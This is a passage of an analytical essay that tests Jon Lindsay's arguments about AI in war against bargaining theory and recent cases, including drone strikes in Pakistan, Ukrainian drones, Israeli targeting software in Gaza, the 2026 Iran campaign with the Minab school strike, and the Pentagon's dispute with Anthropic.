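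"Less than nothing" goes too far when the owner of the robots would lose little in a war. In Sterbenz and Trager's account, a country will carry out a threat if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds its losses from fighting. Suppose a strong country has a 90 percent chance of winning something it values at 10, for an expected gain of 9. If it would lose the equivalent of 15 in soldiers' lives and money, the threat is a bluff. If drones reduce those losses to 2, the threat is believable, and the country doesn't have to prove that it would accept heavy losses.

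Drones do not have this effect between equals. If the other side can still bomb your cities, the war remains costly no matter how little the first strike costs. Sterbenz and Trager expect governments in this position to keep using costly signals. One example is a tripwire force, a small body of troops stationed where an attack would kill them and draw their country into the war.

The political scientist Amy Zegart also doubts that a threat must involve sacrifice to be believable. According to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she surveyed 259 foreign officers studying at American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. She concluded that drones can make threats more believable because a country can keep using them for years. She sees resolve in a long war largely as the ability to keep going, while Lindsay sees it as a willingness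 to accept pain. Her respondents were officers rather than insurgents, and her research concerned advanced drones still in development.

Lindsay's argument is strongest for two powerful states that can hurt each other badly. But the evidence he cites comes from a superpower's campaign against militants, where Sterbenz and Trager would expect threats to work even when they carry little risk for the side making them.

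### Drone strikes in Pakistan

The evidence is *The Drawbacks of Drones* (2022), a statistical study by Erik Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh of American drone strikes in Pakistan and the militant violence that followed. According to Walsh's 2018 chapter, which summarizes the results from an earlier draft, terrorism rose after strikes that killed militants but not after strikes that killed civilians. The increase was greatest in attacks on poorly protected targets in large cities, far from the tribal areas where the drones operated. In 2024 Lindsay called this pattern "consistent with" his argument about resolve.

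It is also consistent with other arguments. Walsh thinks the militants wanted to show supporters that they could still fight, and to press Pakistan's government to stop helping the Americans choose targets. Most of the groups could reach Pakistani cities but not the United States. He also suggests that the strikes pushed separate groups together, because the Americans could not reliably tell one group's members from another's. All of this could be true even if the militants never doubted American resolve. A better test would compare drone strikes with similar attacks by soldiers or crewed aircraft, which put American lives at risk. Human pilots flew the drones in Pakistan from a safe distance, so the case is more about remote warfare than about AI.

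Other researchers found less violence. According to *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, the American program in Pakistan was associated with nine to thirteen fewer insurgent attacks a month in the area it affected, where there had been about twenty-one a month the year before. Both findings could be right if militants moved some of their attacks from this area to the cities. That explanation works less well for Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), who found in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* that armed drone programs in eighteen countries were associated with significant reductions in terrorism.

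The American drone campaign in Pakistan better supports Lindsay's expectation that automated force will prolong conflicts, though for a simpler reason than resolve. Strikes there rose from 36 in 2008 to 122 in 2010, and the United States extended the campaign to several other countries. It also moved from killing leaders to killing lower-ranking fighters. Walsh connects this growth with the low cost of each strike, and a government that loses no pilots faces less pressure at home to stop.

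### Wars that both sides understand

Lindsay also uses bargaining theory to support his wider claim that war is poorly suited to prediction. He reasons that a deal should always be better than fighting, so any war shows that at least one side "must be confused about the true balance of power and interests."

Fearon's own theory allows for wars without such confusion. Two governments may agree on all the facts and still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain, which he calls a commitment problem. In the example of A and B, suppose the territory yields 1 this year and 1 next year. A war this year would decide who gets both years' yields, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A has a 60 percent chance of winning now, but both sides know that B's new weapons will reduce it to 10 percent next year.

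Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 to A. If A waits, the most B can give it this year is the whole territory, worth 1. Next year, a war would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to A, so B could take everything back, and A therefore attacks now. Both would have been better off if A had kept the whole territory this year and a fifth of it next year, which would have given A 1.2 and B 0.8, but nobody could have made B hand over the fifth.

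Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power like this one. He also finds that misjudgment explains long wars poorly. After a few years of fighting, rebels and governments usually know each other's strength quite well, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. In another of his cases, the British government had become more certain by 1939 of what Hitler wanted, and it went to war because it was unwilling to let him have it.

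Lindsay does mention, shortly before his conclusion, that states may break agreements. His 2024 paper lists willingness to keep an agreement among the things the sides may be uncertain about. In the example above, however, A is certain that B will break its promise.

The essay also cites Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), which compares explaining why a particular war began to explaining why a coin came up heads. Even if the comparison is right, it applies only to how wars start. A general who could not predict when a war would start may still be able to forecast how much fuel a tank brigade will use in a week. Lindsay's case against prediction therefore has to rest on what happens during the fighting, above all on enemies who hide and adapt.

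AI could itself cause a sudden shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk a state would attack before its rival developed it. An accurate forecast of the rival's progress could then be the reason for the attack. This is also speculation, but it describes a danger that Lindsay's four predictions leave out.

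### Conflict inside working societies

Lindsay's last prediction concerns repression and gray-zone conflict, which is hostile action short of open war. He thinks the liberal order, the system of trade, law and technical standards in which commercial AI developed, has made conquest less attractive to states but has also given them new ways to harm each other from within. A spy can break into a foreign power company because the company uses the same software as everyone else, and a propagandist can reach foreign voters through the social networks they already use. AI depends on many of the same shared systems, so Lindsay expects it to be more useful for repression and gray-zone conflict than on a battlefield.

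Lindsay asks whether commercial AI and gray-zone conflict have a common cause, and leaves the question to further research. Their growth over the same decades is weak evidence that they do. Nuclear weapons, for example, could have discouraged wars between great powers whether or not those powers traded with each other.

By Lindsay's reasoning, AI should be well suited to hacking, because computer networks follow published standards and an attacker can quickly tell whether an attempt has worked. A model can also practice on simulated networks, but unless somebody is defending them, it doesn't face the adapting opponent who is so important to his argument. A successful break-in also doesn't necessarily get a government what it wants, and Lindsay suspects that AI may only make these long, inconclusive contests more complicated.

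Propaganda is a harder case. Since 2024 OpenAI has repeatedly announced bans on accounts behind influence campaigns. One was an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments, some about the American presidential election. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) that most of the social media posts drew few or no likes, shares or comments, so making text easier to produce does not guarantee readers. However, OpenAI can only report the campaigns it catches, and more effective ones may have escaped it.

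Lindsay is more confident about repression, calling AI "great news for authoritarians." A police state gets data every day from cameras, identity records and censored social networks, and its rulers agree that they want to stay in power. It can also tolerate mistakes. If a program flags ten harmless people for every organizer, the secret police may question all eleven.

China provides some evidence. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition AI. Officials bought more of it after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won these contracts also went on to develop more commercial software, so repression and the AI industry helped each other. The study covers one country and one technology, from before the spread of chatbots. It also looks at visible protest, which is easier for a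 government to measure than loyalty. People who know that the state is reading their messages have good reason to write what officials want to read, which spoils the data much as an enemy's decoys do.

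## How well does the argument fit the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran?

Unlike a police state, which can collect its data from an orderly society, Ukraine has had to collect its data on a battlefield. Lindsay's argument implies that this is about the worst place to find data, but Ukraine has still collected a great deal. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored two million hours of it since 2022. In January 2026 Brave1, the government's accelerator for defense technology, launched the Brave1 Dataroom to give developers battlefield data for their models, and in March the government opened battlefield data for AI training.

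Somebody has to label video before it can be used to train a target-recognition program, for example by marking which gray smudge is a truck. An hour of video showing only an empty field adds very little to the training.

### Drones that finish the flight alone

The best-documented use of AI on Ukrainian drones is narrow. A pilot flies the drone toward the front and picks a target on a screen. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link near the target, and onboard software then steers the drone the rest of the way. In a March 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate at 10 to 20 percent under manual control and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation. At those rates an army needs one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. These estimates don't come from a controlled trial, so some of the gain may come from better crews getting the better drones.

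Finding the target is harder to automate. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, says automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the Russians camouflage them. The company leaves the final strike decision to a person.

The American defense analyst John Arquilla is more impressed. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (August 2026), he called Ukraine's use of AI drones "truly a quantum leap in tactical operations" and expected coordinated swarms to follow. He noted that Russian troops had gained ground more slowly over the previous year than British soldiers did on the Somme in 1916. But mines, artillery and drones flown by human pilots also slow the Russians, so the comparison doesn't show how much AI contributes.

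Lindsay can accept all this, since his 2023 essay made an exception for tactical combat with a simple aim. The origin of the data is harder to reconcile with his argument that fighting damages institutions. In Ukraine, the fighting led soldiers, volunteers and officials to build one, a system for collecting and sharing combat video on a scale that nobody had needed before the invasion. Brave1 also invites foreign firms to try their weapons at the front. Its head promises them feedback that "comes almost instantly," according to *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026). Parnas thought SDI could never be repaired in the field this way.

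Lindsay could reply that Ukraine confirms his theory. The front has moved slowly, so similar vehicles cross similar fields month after month, and a state-backed system collects the results. He treats this kind of institutionalization as the condition for automating a task.

The reply is fair, but it was made after the result was known. To stay testable, the theory must predict something that a rival explanation does not. Suppose the front broke open and the armies began moving fast over new ground. If the software's performance depends on stable routine, it should do much worse and stay worse until the front settles. If it depends on a flow of fresh data, as Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's work suggests, it should recover as soon as developers have labeled enough new video, even while the armies are still moving.

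### Gaza: software or rules?

Israel's two best-known targeting programs, the Gospel and Lavender, are what Lindsay calls decision support systems, software that gives people intelligence or options but does not itself fire a weapon. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to bomb. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and reported that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. He also reported that it had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

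Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, writes that these tools took Israel from 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The comparison comes from Aviv Kochavi, who was chief of the Israeli general staff during the eleven-day war of May 2021 and was describing the Gospel's use in that war. The figures therefore predate the war that began in October 2023, and they include all nominated targets, whether or not the nominations were correct.

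In a March 2026 article that Georgia Tech (2026) republished, Lindsay argued that "lax Israeli rules of engagement likely matter more than automation bias" in explaining the civilian deaths. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's answer too much weight. Arquilla thinks the deaths do show this tendency, and that the people with the final say are deferring to the software.

The officers Abraham interviewed gave evidence for both views. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man, although they knew that roughly one in ten was wrong. This looks like automation bias, but an officer whose superiors have approved the list and want it finished quickly may be following a policy while knowing that the machine makes mistakes. The officers also said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, which is plainly a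 matter of rules.

The effects of the two causes also multiply. Suppose an army makes 50 strikes and accepts two civilian deaths in each, or 100 in total. Looser rules that accept ten deaths per strike would raise the total to 500. Software that supplies 1,000 targets under the stricter rule would raise it to 2,000, and both changes together would raise it to 10,000. Sullivan argues that because the law of war requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage one strike at a time, more targets can mean many more deaths even if every target is lawful and every strike passes the test.

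Lindsay is right that commanders wrote the rules, and they also chose to ask for more targets. But without the software they would have run out of targets sooner, which would have limited the damage a permissive rule could do. As Sullivan acknowledges, the programs' accuracy is still unknown outside the Israeli military.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, American forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the opening pace was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

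Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that brings together satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and older records. Officers plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Anthropic's language model Claude runs inside Maven, and accounts of its role differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it to generate and rank the first day's targets. The New York Times reported that it does not create targets directly but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. According to Lindsay, Maven spots possible targets and Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities.

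Lindsay's March article credits the speed of the campaign to "many decades of investment and experience." He traces this history from the computerized air defenses of the 1950s through Igloo White, a Vietnam War program that fed sensor data to a central computer to direct bombing, to the special operations raids after 2001. In his account, AI can help at every stage of targeting only because many people maintain the data and the machines.

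This agrees with Lindsay's 2020 book, but is less easily reconciled with his 2023 forecast of disappointment in combat, since a thousand strikes in a day is combat. He could answer that choosing targets is office work, done by analysts with databases far from the enemy, and that he had listed intelligence analysis among the promising tasks. That answer is consistent, but if most of the work in an air war counts as office work, his forecast about combat leaves out much of how the United States fights.

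### The school at Minab

One of the strikes on the first day hit a girls' elementary school beside a naval base in the southern city of Minab. It killed at least 150 people, about 120 of them children, and some counts reach 175. Central Command's investigators submitted their report in April, according to a letter from 25 senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released the findings in late November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

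In March these officials blamed ordinary human error and thought the new technology was an unlikely cause. Later accounts are more complicated. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed by 2019 that the supposed naval building had become a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the database.

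In July, sources told CNN that alerts in the target-development software had warned that the intelligence was years out of date. Commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency," according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

In September Bloomberg reported that investigators also blamed overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary by a fierce critic of the administration, adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

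The July and September accounts seem to conflict, since in one commanders ignored warnings and in the other the program failed to warn them. Both could be true if the alerts gave only the age of a record, but staff assumed that Maven would also detect when newer pictures contradicted the record.

Before the war, officials had also cut about 90 percent of the Pentagon's program for preventing civilian harm, former staff told ProPublica. Erfan reports that Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) places Minab alongside American strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021 that also killed civilians.

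Most of this supports Lindsay. The prediction was bad because it relied on bad data, and the data was bad because an organization had failed to pass on what one of its analysts knew. But a machine could also have performed the missing step. By 2018 satellite images showed brightly painted walls and a soccer field. Semafor describes software that can compare such images over time, but could not establish whether anyone had asked for a comparison. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. More automation might have saved the school if somebody had decided beforehand that the intelligence was worth rechecking. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them."

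### Targets without victory

Arquilla argues that bombing an enemy's homeland has seldom won a war by itself, and that AI has not changed this. Korea ended in a draw and Vietnam in defeat, despite massive bombing. Iran did not give in either. In July the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory."

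That is close to Lindsay's warning that armies with vague or disputed goals end up measuring their own activity. A program can count destroyed launchers, but whether losing them will make a government yield depends on that government's resolve, which satellite images don't show.

Arquilla's history also makes the Iran war weaker evidence about AI. If strategic bombing failed for 75 years without AI, another failure shows that AI did not make a poor strategy succeed, but it does not show how well AI performed the tasks it was used for. The war also involved a blockade, sanctions and diplomacy, so Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* says it is a mistake to credit or blame air power alone. Arquilla's calculation that 500 targets a day leaves under three minutes for each is misleading because it assumes that one team reviews them one at a time. Fifty teams working at once would have more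 than two hours per target. The number of teams and the time they took are not public.

Arquilla and Lindsay agree that AI is good at predicting repairs and managing supplies, and that it has not solved strategy. They disagree about its use in combat. Arquilla wants the US military to shift its AI effort toward drones that support troops in battle, the area where Lindsay was most doubtful in his 2023 essay. Evidence from Ukraine so far supports Arquilla's view, at least for the last stretch of a drone's flight.

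### The Pentagon and Anthropic

On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security because the company limited how the military could use Claude. The label had historically applied to firms from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about mass surveillance of Americans and about weapons that choose whom to kill on their own. The Pentagon wanted the model without such restrictions, according to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). Less than 24 hours after Anthropic was labeled a risk, the military was reportedly using Claude in Iran.

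In Lindsay's umbrella example, the owner alone decides how much getting wet matters. In this case, a supplier and a customer both claimed the right to decide what a prediction machine was for, before any commander had given it a task. The case supports Lindsay's view that judgment in national security is disputed. It also involves a party his essay hardly considers, the company that builds preferences into the product.

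But the dispute did not keep Claude out of the war. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, which makes any single company's objections easier to ignore. Contested judgment may therefore determine which model an army buys without preventing it from automating the work.

### Does bureaucracy help or hinder?

Sullivan agrees with Lindsay that military institutions differ from commercial ones, but concludes that armies will adopt AI faster because of this difference. A hospital that buys a bad program may face a lawsuit, whereas when an army buys one, taxpayers cover the bill and civilians where it fights suffer the worst errors. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from learning how often the program was wrong. Sullivan points out that the Pentagon, in its January 2026 AI strategy, told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater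 danger than using imperfectly aligned AI. In 2025, the department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI companies.

Lindsay could answer that armies can adopt AI without succeeding with it. He too expects contractors and officials to oversell AI, so armies might rush to buy systems that then disappoint. The two positions are compatible, but if secrecy hides errors as well as Sullivan thinks, the disappointment may never become visible enough to slow the buying or confirm his forecast.

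Paul Scharre, who wrote the CNAS article, shares Lindsay's concern about poisoned data and false confidence. He expects warfare to become too fast for people to supervise everything, so they "will be forced to trust the AI system." He still wants the United States to move faster, and says "sclerotic bureaucracies," slow purchasing and resistance to change are holding it back. In Lindsay's view, bureaucracy also keeps the records that AI depends on.

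Minab offers evidence for both Scharre and Lindsay. An analyst's note sat outside the target database for seven years, which is the kind of bureaucratic sclerosis Scharre complains about. But the civilian-harm staff were also part of the bureaucracy, and the Pentagon had cut almost all of them before the war. Kane and Chaudhry take a position in between. They welcome the removal of old barriers to adoption but find that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to test what it buys. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. Lindsay could add that reformers in a hurry find it hard to tell a useless procedure from one that prevents mistakes.

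Anthony King, a British scholar of the armed forces, holds the view closest to Lindsay's. In his 2025 book *AI, Automation, and War*, King argues that AI mainly helps people with planning, targeting and cyber operations, and that it works only where soldiers and civilian engineers form teams around it. He emphasizes the partnership between armies and technology companies, which he calls a military-tech complex, more than Lindsay does. The Iran campaign, planned on Palantir software that included Anthropic's model, fits that description well, and Lindsay could accept it too. But both men draw their conclusions from systems that still need large staffs. A model that could maintain its own databases and repair its own software would test both arguments equally.
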